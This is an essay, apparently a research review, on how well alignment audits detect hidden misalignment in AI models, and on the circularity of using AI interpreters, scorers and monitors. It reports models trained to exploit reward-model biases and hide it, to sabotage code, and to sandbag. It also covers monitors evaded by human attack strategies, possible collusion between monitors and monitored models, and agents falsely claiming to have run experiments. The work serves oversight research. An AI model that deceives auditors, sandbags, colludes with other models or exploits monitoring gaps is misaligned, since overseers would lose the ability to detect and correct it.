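This model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, has since appeared in other tests. Some of its training text described an invented academic paper about reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during training. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher grades to recipes with chocolate and lower grades to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Noticing chocolate in every recipe is not enough for an auditor to win. The auditor must discover that the model has learned that these preferences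 are grading errors and exploits them.

Other tests are more lenient. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditing agent submit up to ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and the agent succeeds if a judge model marks any of them correct. Wrong guesses are not penalised, and every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour.

A real auditor doesn't know whether a model has a flaw, and an agent that always lists ten suspected flaws would be no help with a clean model. A full test therefore needs to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of flawed models that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean models that it flags. Measuring false alarms requires including clean models without telling the auditors which ones are clean.

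### Anthropic's record up to April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, counts four exercises in which the company tried its auditing process on intentionally misaligned models. The audits detected misaligned models in every exercise except the latest. This is the earlier work:

| Models | Flaw | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | A hidden motivation, made hard to discover | People, using some of the current methods | Found the behaviour and its cause |
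| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ten quirks, produced by instructions in the system prompt | An agent alone | Found 7 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Subtle misalignment in four models, from realistic variants of normal training | An agent, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than the comparison models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A drive to undermine Anthropic in three models, with no training to hide it | A person working with an agent | Found all three and flagged neither of two benign models |

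The latest exercise brings the total to five, so Anthropic presumably does not count every row as a full exercise. It also counts an exercise as a success even if the audit missed some of the flaws. One of the three quirks the agent missed was passive sandbagging on research tasks, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability. Anthropic considers that quirk relevant to the risks it was assessing.

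The Sonnet 4 exercise shows that false alarms can be hard to count. In all four misaligned models, the human reviewers found deception-related behaviour that would have triggered a major investigation in a real product. They also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four comparison models, as a side effect of how Anthropic had trained them. If an auditor had flagged one of these comparison models, the answer key would have counted it as a false alarm even though the model's behaviour was concerning.

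The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that the clean result on the Sonnet 4.5 models depended on a person reading transcripts to catch the saboteurs, and that automated agents on their own missed subtle sabotage.

In the latest exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs and other flaws into code, but only after the model had worked in several sessions that shared an external memory file. The audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that an audit would have trouble detecting, but had not trained the model to disguise it or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar situations.

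The audit probably missed the sabotage because a behavioural audit can only detect behaviour that it provokes, and this behaviour appears under conditions that the audit did not recreate. Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use detects the sabotage, and its training monitors detect the data that produced it. Anthropic also says that its staff do not currently use models in a way that would trigger the behaviour, so a model like this would do no harm until that changed, for example because of a new tool. This is only limited reassurance, because Anthropic's agents often get new tools.

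### How much seven out of ten can prove

Finding seven quirks out of ten suggests a detection rate of about 70%, but ten cases leave a lot of room for luck. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the lowest and highest detection rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a 95% interval, the limits are the values of p that solve

P(7 or more found out of 10) = Σₖ₌₇¹⁰ C(10, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

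P(7 or fewer found out of 10) = Σₖ₌₀⁷ C(10, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k quirks from ten. The solutions are p = 0.348 and p = 0.933, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 35% to 93%.

The difference matters a great deal when an audit finds nothing. Suppose again that the chance of a flaw was 10% before the audit and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit detects 93% of flaws, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.7%. If it detects 35%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 6.8%.

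The other results are even weaker evidence. By the same method, finding three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a detection rate as low as 29%, and flagging neither of two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. An audit would have to find the flaw in 36 out of 36 organisms to show that its detection rate is at least 90%.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume the flaws are a random sample of the kind the auditor cares about. Researchers instead pick flaws that they can think of and know how to train. Running more audits on the same models does not fix this. Sheshadri and colleagues audited each of their 56 models 16 times with every set of tools, or 896 audits per set, which gives a precise success rate for those models, but the benchmark has only 14 different behaviours.

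### Do tools that look inside the model help?

Most of Anthropic's results come from behavioural auditing, in which an agent talks to the model, puts it in simulated situations and observes what it does. The exercise in which the audit missed the planted flaw is a good argument for examining the model's activations as well, because a flaw that stays dormant throughout an audit might still leave a trace there.

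The Mythos Preview audit did use some internal techniques. Anthropic reports that natural language autoencoders picked up signs that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection when it cheated on a training task. The researchers also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, then repeated the behavioural tests. The model cooperated somewhat more with harmful system prompts and misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that this suppression would reliably expose a model that misbehaves only when a situation seems real. The obvious way to check would be to try it on a model organism with that flaw.

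AuditBench offers the broadest comparison of behavioural and internal tools. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to show behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with synthetic documents. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. After the more effective one, the models admitted to their behaviour on only 1% to 2% of test prompts.

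An agent that could only chat with the models found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools, which were also behavioural, raised this to more than 50% by having an auxiliary model write a wide variety of prompts and giving the agent all the responses.

Internal tools had mixed results, and activation oracles did best. In one group of models, whose behaviours were planted using documents, they beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and for opposition to AI regulation they raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. But their answers were sometimes too general or noisy to be useful. Sparse autoencoders helped less. In one case, though, the most active features on 50 generic prompts included "AI governance and oversight" and "regulatory frameworks", and the agent correctly guessed where to look.

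Some tools produced the right evidence without improving the audit, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. When a judge read a tool's output directly, the output was often enough to identify the hidden behaviour, but an agent with the same tool still failed. Agents tended to use a good tool five or ten times and then go back to chatting with the target model. They also followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and took it for an incidental habit. A tool's accuracy when tested alone is therefore a poor guide to how well an automated auditor will do with it.

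#### Natural language autoencoders in the auditing game

The clearest result in favour of internal tools comes from the Haiku 3.5 model that puts chocolate in recipes, where natural language autoencoders raised the success rate from under 3% to 12–15%. Anthropic's agents had no access to the training data in this comparison. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the activations throughout the response. Some of these descriptions attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked knowledge of the original paper on the Haiku model.

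The descriptions mainly helped agents connect the symptoms to a single cause, and did not significantly increase the number of symptoms found. They were unnecessary when an agent could search only the pretraining documents, because it usually searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test.

The researchers also had an advantage over an ordinary auditor because they knew where to look. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same organism had located a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often revealed individual preferences but not the motivation behind them. An auditor who did not already know the flaw would have had to guess the layer or train several autoencoders.

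#### Comparing a model with its original

If an auditor has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training, it makes sense to examine what changed. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, run the same prompt through both versions and subtract one set of activations from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model)

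An activation verbalizer, trained only on ordinary activations of the original model, then describes Δ in text.

The researchers tested this method on 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four open models, with each version concealing a different secret word. Although the prompts were neutral and never mentioned the secret words, the descriptions included the secret word for most versions. It appeared most often at tokens before the user's message, so the method could expose the flaw before the model had received a question or written anything. An auditor might therefore be able to use a tool like this to detect a harmful model without knowing how to trigger its harmful behaviour.

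In a control test, the word "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in the descriptions whichever word the model was concealing, so the successes with those two words are weak evidence that the audit can detect a concealed word.

Extra training on activation differences made the verbalizer better at naming the secret word. For versions of Qwen2.5 7B that it had not seen in training, the share of descriptions naming the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the share naming other versions' secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share naming the correct word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

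A secret word is an easy target, because one noun gives the whole answer. The researchers also tested three versions of Qwen with a broader flaw, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly in general. An agent had to work out what the training had taught, and its answers earned grades from 1 to 5:

| Training data | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Chat only |
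|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The activation difference lens is an older method that needs no training. It converts the activation differences into likely words, and amplifies the differences to see how the model's writing changes. The autoencoder did worse on average, partly because its descriptions usually opened with a remark about genre, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned finance only in passing. The agent mistook these recurring remarks for the main finding.

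All three internal methods beat the chat-only agent, which could send no more than five prompts. AuditBench's agents had far more freedom to investigate. The two results, which seem to conflict, are consistent if internal tools help most when an auditor has little opportunity to observe the model's behaviour.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with emergent misalignment, models with backdoors (behaviours set off by a particular trigger), and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They report that neurons help an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and that their auditing methods can find them from the weights. In a related test, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword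 or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

#### Deliberate and innocent underperformance

Sandbagging is harder to detect because a model that hides an ability can look just like one that lacks it. In an auditing game that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions. Another team could not reliably tell these from the benign models. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, were more promising than behavioural tests. But basic probes were not enough, because other behaviours that the first team had trained into the models could make them give wrong results.

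Further training worked better. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

These tests would matter little if planted flaws were nothing like accidental ones. There are reasons to think planted flaws could be either easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

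Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly giving a finished model narrow training, which can leave an obvious trace. One AuditBench model gives glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everybody else. Chatting with it seldom reveals this. But when an agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced lines such as "I'm working at Anthropic on AI safety", because its training conversations had involved Anthropic staff. The agent sent such lines back to the model and discovered the trigger. A flaw that emerged gradually from months of varied training might not leave such an obvious trace.

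Comparing two versions of a model is also easiest when the flaw is artificial. OpenAI has used sparse autoencoders for similar comparisons, and notes that the approach works only when two closely related models exist. The features that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that a verbalizer trained on Qwen2.5 7B became unusable on a coding version of the model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens.

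Subtraction also tends to cancel anything both versions share. Anthropic believes that the blackmail seen in tests of Claude models comes from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Comparing the finished model with the pretrained one could easily miss such a flaw.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones, which no one designs, because researchers sometimes build them to defeat an audit, as in the exercise with the memory file. But most organisms in Anthropic's record were not especially well hidden, which weakens this argument. The company extensively optimised only one of them, the Haiku 3.5 model, to make its flaw hard to discover. Agents with natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data succeeded on that model at most 15% of the time.

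Ordinary training can also hide a flaw without anyone intending it. Anthropic argues that a model that is misaligned in most situations will probably show it during training, which penalises the bad behaviour it detects, so any misalignment that survives is more likely to be careful and covert. A model that is misaligned only in rare situations, it argues, may never be penalised for it. Its behaviour could therefore be blatant once triggered, but an audit is unlikely to find the trigger. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as stronger evidence against broad misalignment, and relies more on monitoring real use to catch the narrow kind. A model trained to openly sabotage the company does not closely resemble either case.

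Detection rates in AuditBench also depended partly on how researchers trained the flawed models. The same 14 behaviours were substantially easier to find when planted with documents than with conversations, and harder to find after one method of training the models not to confess than after the other. It is unclear which training methods, if any, produce flaws like those that arise naturally.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. It studied unexpected behaviour from ordinary use and found that reading activations did not help agents predict the effect of changing a prompt. That is a different task from finding a hidden goal, but the result is still a reason not to assume that success on models with planted flaws will carry over to other models.

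Shone and Dunlap's work on "unlearning", training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, is more encouraging. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Nobody had planted that flaw, although the researchers knew what they were looking for.

Real incidents could provide more tests of this kind. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators increasingly need to explain why. Each confirmed case reveals a flaw that arose naturally, so auditors who have not heard about the incident could examine the same version of the model to see whether they find the flaw. These tests would still leave out flaws that have not yet been discovered.

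## Is it circular to trust an AI interpreter?

Much of the evidence in an alignment audit now consists of one AI system's account of another. Critics object that this is circular, and their argument has four steps:

1. An auditor can't tell from model A's behaviour whether it is aligned, and so asks model B to examine A's internals.
2. B is a neural network trained in much the same way as A, so the auditor has the same reasons to doubt B.
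3. If model C checks B's work, the auditor has the same reasons to doubt C.
4. Adding more models therefore never gives the auditor a good reason to trust A.

Dana makes a similar point to step 2 in *On Interpretability's Robustness*, arguing that nobody can prove that interpretability tools in general will work on new cases, and that the same is true of the models they are supposed to explain. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *DECODE*, a system for reviewing feature labels, in response to what they call a "self-referential validation loop", in which language models both write explanations and grade them. On step 3, the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluating agents.

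Step 2 is too strong. An auditor can use B's labels as long as they are accurate. Accuracy is a much narrower requirement than alignment in every situation, and it is easier to measure. Step 4 fails if any check along the way depends on something other than a model's opinion, such as a measurement.

### Three problems under one name

The word "circular" covers several different worries. Suppose a subject model has a feature that is active when nobody seems to be monitoring it. An interpreter labels the feature "privacy settings", and a scorer accepts the label. There are three ways this could have happened:

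- **Infinite regress.** The scorer was unreliable, and nobody had checked it. Any model brought in to check it would need checking too.
- **Correlated errors.** The interpreter and the scorer had similar training and misread the same texts in the same way.
- **A motive to mislead.** The interpreter recognised what the feature does and chose a harmless label to protect the subject model.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others:

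| Remedy | Infinite regress | Correlated errors | Motive to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with known answers | Stop it where an answer key exists | Reveal them in the cases tested | Little help if the interpreter recognises the test |
| Causal interventions | Stop it for the claim tested | Reveal them if the result contradicts the claim | Expose false claims but not omissions |
| A weaker, better-trusted interpreter | Stops it only if the trust has independent grounds | Little help | Helps |
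| Interpreters from different developers | No help | Some help | Makes coordination less likely |
| Claims that are easier to check than to find | Stop it if a person or a simple program can do the checking | Reveal them in the claims checked | Expose false claims but not omissions |

### Epistemic circularity

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty with the human senses. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way is to collect many beliefs that people formed by perception and count how many are true, but checking those beliefs requires perception too. If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I have to look out of the window, or at a photograph, to find out whether you are right.

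Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is already relying on perception, which Alston calls epistemic circularity. The argument is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability needs premises drawn from that source.

Alston thought that a good track record can still justify the belief that perception is reliable, provided people can have justified beliefs through perception without first showing that it is reliable. But a track-record argument cannot persuade someone who doubts perception, because that person will also doubt the premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later remark by Alston that the same could be claimed for gazing into a crystal ball: if it is reliable, its track record will show that it is. This kind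 of argument therefore does not help anyone decide which sources to trust.

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave a simpler example in 2000. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and concludes the gauge was right. After doing the same on many other days, she decides the gauge has a perfect record and must be reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping.

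Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, describes Roxanne's procedure as a "no-lose investigation", because she knows in advance that it can't produce any evidence against the gauge. Bayes' rule shows why a test like this is uninformative:

odds that the gauge is reliable, after the test = odds before × P(perfect record | reliable) / P(perfect record | unreliable)

Roxanne would record perfect agreement whether or not the gauge worked. The probability of a perfect record is therefore 1 in both cases, so the record doesn't change the odds that the gauge works. If she compared the gauge with a dipstick, a faulty gauge would probably disagree with it at some point, so a perfect record would be evidence that the gauge works.

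Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places Roxanne's mistake earlier, when she believed the gauge about the fuel with no reason to think it reliable. In his view, there is nothing especially wrong with using a questionable source to assess itself. If Barnett is right, an auditor with no independent reason to trust an interpreter should not rely on its labels for anything, even for features unrelated to safety.

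### Is an AI scorer like the fuel gauge?

An AI scorer can grade an AI interpreter without the circularity in Roxanne's case. In simulation and detection tests, a program compares the scorer's predictions with activations recorded from the subject model. Those recordings provide an independent check, as the dipstick would for Roxanne. In OpenAI's 2023 study, most labels failed such a test even though GPT-4 was both the interpreter and the scorer.

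The comparison with Roxanne is much closer when the grade comes only from a model. Suppose an interpreter describes an activation as "wants to please the user", and a judge model rates this description as convincing. Nothing has been measured, and if the interpreter and the judge are the same model, this is bootstrapping. Asking the interpreter whether its descriptions are accurate would be even less useful. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared that kind of test to asking a man whether he is honest.

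Many real tests fall between these extremes because they use real measurements but too rarely reject a bad label. Kim and colleagues provide figures for 233 features of Gemma 2 9B. A rule that used only automated measures accepted 84% of the features with good explanations, but also 58% of the "noisy" features, whose activating texts had no common pattern to explain. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a feature is well explained rather than noisy by only about 1.4 (0.84 / 0.58). If the two kinds were equally common, a feature that passed would have about a 59% chance of being well explained. The 233 features were harder than average, so the rule may do better on typical ones.

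An AI helped write even the answer key in this study. One researcher and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the features independently, and the researcher then consulted Claude's reasons before choosing the final labels. Human reviewers can lose their independence in the same way. One of the three experts tended to read the AI explanations before the texts, and Kim and colleagues attribute three of that expert's changed labels to this habit.

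An auditor also has less excuse than Roxanne, who has no particular reason to doubt her gauge, because AI interpreters have well-documented faults. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that someone who has a reason to think a source unreliable can't remove that doubt by consulting the source again. The auditor therefore needs outside evidence to trust an AI interpreter.

AI interpreters are not basic sources in Alston's sense, because we can check their claims without relying on them. A person can read the texts that activate a feature, and a program can measure what happens when the feature is suppressed. But AI interpreters could become basic in practice if models grew so complex that people could not judge any claim about a model without another AI's help.

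### Shared mistakes

Using a second AI to check the first would work very well if their errors were unrelated. If one accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, only 0.5% of false claims would be accepted by both. At worst, the less accurate AI would accept every false claim that the more accurate one accepts, and the share accepted by both would be 5%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. The rate depends on each model's error rate on false claims, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ:

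FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The term p₁p₂ is the rate at which both models would err on the same claim if their errors were unrelated, and the rest is the effect of correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both would accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated.

The researchers tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on five collections of factual claims. They recorded the models' written verdicts and trained linear probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. Using probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written verdicts (0.28 compared with 0.25), so looking inside the models did not make the two checks more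 independent.

#### Interpreters from different developers

A natural remedy is to choose an interpreter and a scorer from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports this. It found that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture. It also found that errors are more correlated between more accurate models.

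The benefit may be small, however. With one kind of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, it also lowered the correlation but slightly raised false agreement, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain this. In the example with two 20% error rates, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower false agreement to 6.3%. An auditor choosing a second checker should therefore care more about its accuracy than who made it.

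Using a large panel of models or a different kind of system doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models on grading tasks and found that their errors were correlated. Shared training data is one possible reason, but the study could not separate it from others, such as a reluctance to award top grades.

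The problem may also get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend. People are likely to rely on AI checkers most when they struggle to spot the models' mistakes themselves, which is also when the checkers may be most likely to share those mistakes.

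None of these studies measured errors in feature labels, so their figures don't apply directly to interpreters. But in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, the larger models agreed with one another somewhat more than with people, which hints at a similar pattern.

An interpreter can also share weaknesses with its subject. A natural language autoencoder starts out as copies of its subject, so if the subject has learned to conceal something, the autoencoder might conceal it too. Torrielli and colleagues' tests with secret words don't show whether this happens, because their verbalizers were trained on the original model, not on the versions that were hiding a word.

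#### Catching contradictions

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false.

But if both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. In the researchers' example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so the check shows a false-agreement rate of at least 6% and misses the other 4%. A model trained to avoid contradictions could pass the check while being wrong just as often.

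The same problem arises with vision. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant alternative to reliable vision is vision that errs at random, in which case contradictions would reveal the errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that vision might err systematically, and we would go on trusting it. Similarly, an auditor can expose an interpreter's careless guessing by asking it the same question in opposite forms, but this will not expose a consistent misreading of what a feature does.

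### Evidence that does not depend on the interpreter's word

Tests with known answers end the regress of using one interpreter to check another. When researchers compile a program into a small transformer or train a flaw into a language model, they know what the interpreter should find because they put it there. They can then count how often it is right without assuming that it is reliable.

The remaining difficulty is an ordinary problem of generalisation. Alston defines a source as reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs in the kinds of situation where people normally use it. An interpreter's record on tiny transformers or planted flaws comes from situations quite unlike the audit of a frontier model. Dana gives examples of earlier tools that seemed sound and later failed. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a classifier's output, could change under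 simple transformations that did not affect the classifier. Causal tracing was supposed to locate facts inside a language model so that researchers could edit them, but later work showed that it did not locate them.

Testing an interpreter on questions with known answers also requires that the interpreter hasn't already learned those answers. Haklay and colleagues showed that Claude could recite much of a published circuit from memory. An interpreter with a motive to mislead could also answer honestly whenever it recognised a test.

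When there is no answer key, an auditor can test the interpreter's claim with a causal intervention, such as swapping Texas for California in the Dallas question. The interpreter predicts the result, but the result itself comes from running the model being audited. If the prediction is wrong, the claim fails no matter how many other models agree with it.

An AI interpreter's experiments can only support its explanations if someone checks that they took place. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes MechEvalAgent, a system that evaluates research by AI agents. It checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether the experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether the findings extend to new cases. According to the talk, agents can claim to have run ablation studies, which remove a component to see what changes, when their code shows that they didn't. Rerunning the code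 with ordinary software exposes such false reports, but people still have to judge whether the experiment tested the right thing.

Omissions are the more serious problem because they leave the auditor with no claim to test. Intervening on a feature can refute a claim that it is harmless, but only if the interpreter makes that claim. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing some of the features and experiments independently of the interpreter.

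### What if the interpreter has a motive to mislead?

Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that language models can coordinate to produce misleading labels for features. An auditor therefore can't assume that the interpreters in use today are unable to do this, though the finding doesn't show that they do.

Anthropic describes a dilemma in a post on its Alignment Science Blog. If the models that would do alignment research are misaligned and motivated to sabotage it, developers must either give up their best tools or trust them and risk unnoticed sabotage.

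#### Using a weaker model that people trust more

One way to avoid the circularity is to use an older, less capable model as the checker. In its April 2026 risk assessment, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models can't reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across a large volume of real use, so warning signs should have appeared by now if they had such goals. This is a reason to trust Opus 4.6 that doesn't depend on another model's assessment of it. Anthropic gives this kind of reasoning less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

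The drawback is a less capable checker. In He and colleagues' tests, for instance, GPT-4o mini wrote less accurate labels than GPT-5. A trustworthy checker can also be easy to fool. Anthropic uses Opus 4.6 to monitor its staff's AI agents, and a member of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in this monitor. It caught 14 of 15 attacks written by models but almost none of those that used the best human-devised strategy.

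The monitoring system also has coverage gaps that a model could in principle exploit. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to do so, partly because neither it nor earlier models mentioned these gaps when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. This resembles Reid's example, because a model that intended to exploit a gap would have good reason not to mention it.

Even copies of the same model can sometimes check one another. Anthropic notes that a model that rarely misbehaves can help supervise others if their failures are independent. This condition is hard to meet, because if a phrase triggers the bad behaviour, a monitor that reads the whole conversation will also see the phrase and may misbehave too.

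#### Anthropic's case against collusion

Anthropic used Claude models extensively as graders, monitors and scorers while training and evaluating Mythos Preview. It acknowledges that these models could have colluded with Mythos Preview by systematically helping it hide signs of misalignment, but considers this unlikely.

Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts in important settings, such as monitoring training and scoring automated behavioural tests. They did not find many important cases that the scoring models had missed, and they saw no sign of deliberate tampering with scores.

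For a substantial minority of this review, researchers picked transcripts without relying on a model's scores, for example at random or by searching for particular strings of text. That part matters most, because a colluding scorer could give the worst transcripts harmless scores and so hide them from reviewers who choose what to read by score. It is good evidence against widespread collusion, but weaker evidence against collusion limited to rare, high-stakes cases, which a sample might not include.

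The other reason comes from honeypots, situations designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. Anthropic tested whether models acting as monitors would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of themselves, and saw nothing concerning. But it ran only a few small investigations, and the grading was largely automatic. It also says that a model wrote the scenarios and that they were probably not very realistic.

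Claude Opus 4.6 did that grading, so the test did not rely simply on Mythos Preview's assessment of itself. It still depends on Opus 4.6 being trustworthy and able to recognise what it is shown. The manual review is therefore the more important of the two reasons, because only there did people look at the evidence directly.

### Checking can be easier than finding

An auditor can safely use an untrusted interpreter if its claims are easy to check. For example, an interpreter gave researchers a lead on why Claude was replying in Russian. Finding the cause without that lead might have taken a long time, but once the researchers had the faulty training data, they could confirm the fault without trusting the interpreter.

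Mathematics has taken this approach furthest. Mathematicians can accept an AI-written proof that is too long for anyone to read if it passes a proof checker such as Lean. The author states the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People can inspect that program or write another version to compare with it, and its result is the same whether a professor or a dishonest AI wrote the proof. They also need to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

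This arrangement deals with all three forms of circularity. The chain of checking ends at a small program, the program does not share the AI's mistakes, and the AI's motives cannot make an invalid step valid.

Simple programs can check claims in interpretability too, but these claims are much narrower. A program can measure how closely predicted activations match real ones, or how an intervention changes the output. These results cover only the inputs tested, whereas a proof covers every case the theorem describes. Formal guarantees about circuits would come closer to a proof, but nobody has written a formal statement of "this model is aligned" for a program to check.

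#### Testing interpretability methods by their usefulness

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a way to check progress in interpretability automatically. A program would test whether the method that produced an explanation helps to predict what the subject model does, so no model would have to judge whether the explanation is good.

The tasks would have answers that are hard to predict from behaviour alone but possible to verify. For example, a task might be to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's success. Researchers can find the correct answers by brute-force search, then reuse them to test any number of methods.

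One agent develops an interpretability method using a set of training tasks, and another applies it to tasks that the first agent has never seen. A program compares the results with what the second agent achieves without the method. In simplified form, the reward is

R = average over unseen tasks of Rₜ(gain in performance, saving in computation)

where Rₜ is the reward function for task t. A method tailored to a single task would earn little, so the agent has to find structure in the model that is useful for many purposes. The post estimates that about 25 tasks would be enough.

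Testing an interpretability method against the subject model's behaviour avoids bootstrapping, because that behaviour determines the right answers and the method can fail. Existing methods have failed tests of this general kind. For example, natural language autoencoders failed when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used them to predict the effect of changing a prompt.

The post also rules out tasks that need a model as the judge, because an agent trained on them would eventually learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This limits the proposal's use in auditing, since an auditor searching for situations in which a model would behave badly needs some judge of what counts as bad. The auditor could still apply a method developed on other tasks to this search, but only with limited optimisation against the judge.

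Success on the checkable tasks may not carry over to the questions that matter most for alignment. According to the post, a good method should help distinguish deliberate sandbagging from ordinary failure, because both that question and some of the training tasks concern what a model is capable of. The post argues that there is much less reason to expect help with a model that schemes towards a long-term goal, if the goal extends far beyond anything in the training tasks. It puts the chance that automated research would lead to a full and understandable reconstruction of a network, which it argues would be almost enough to solve alignment, at only 5%.

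For other parts of alignment research, no simple program may be able to check the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expects conceptual work to be harder to evaluate than experiments, because having people think about an argument is a comparatively weak test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything, because much of this research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

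*Automation collapse* describes the two options people have if they want to rely on safety methods written by an AI. They can work out afterwards what the AI did and why the result is safe, which may be as hard as doing the research themselves. Or they can find a good reason to trust the whole system before it starts, but anyone who had such a reason would already know how to build a safe, highly capable AI.

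## What can human spot-checks guarantee?

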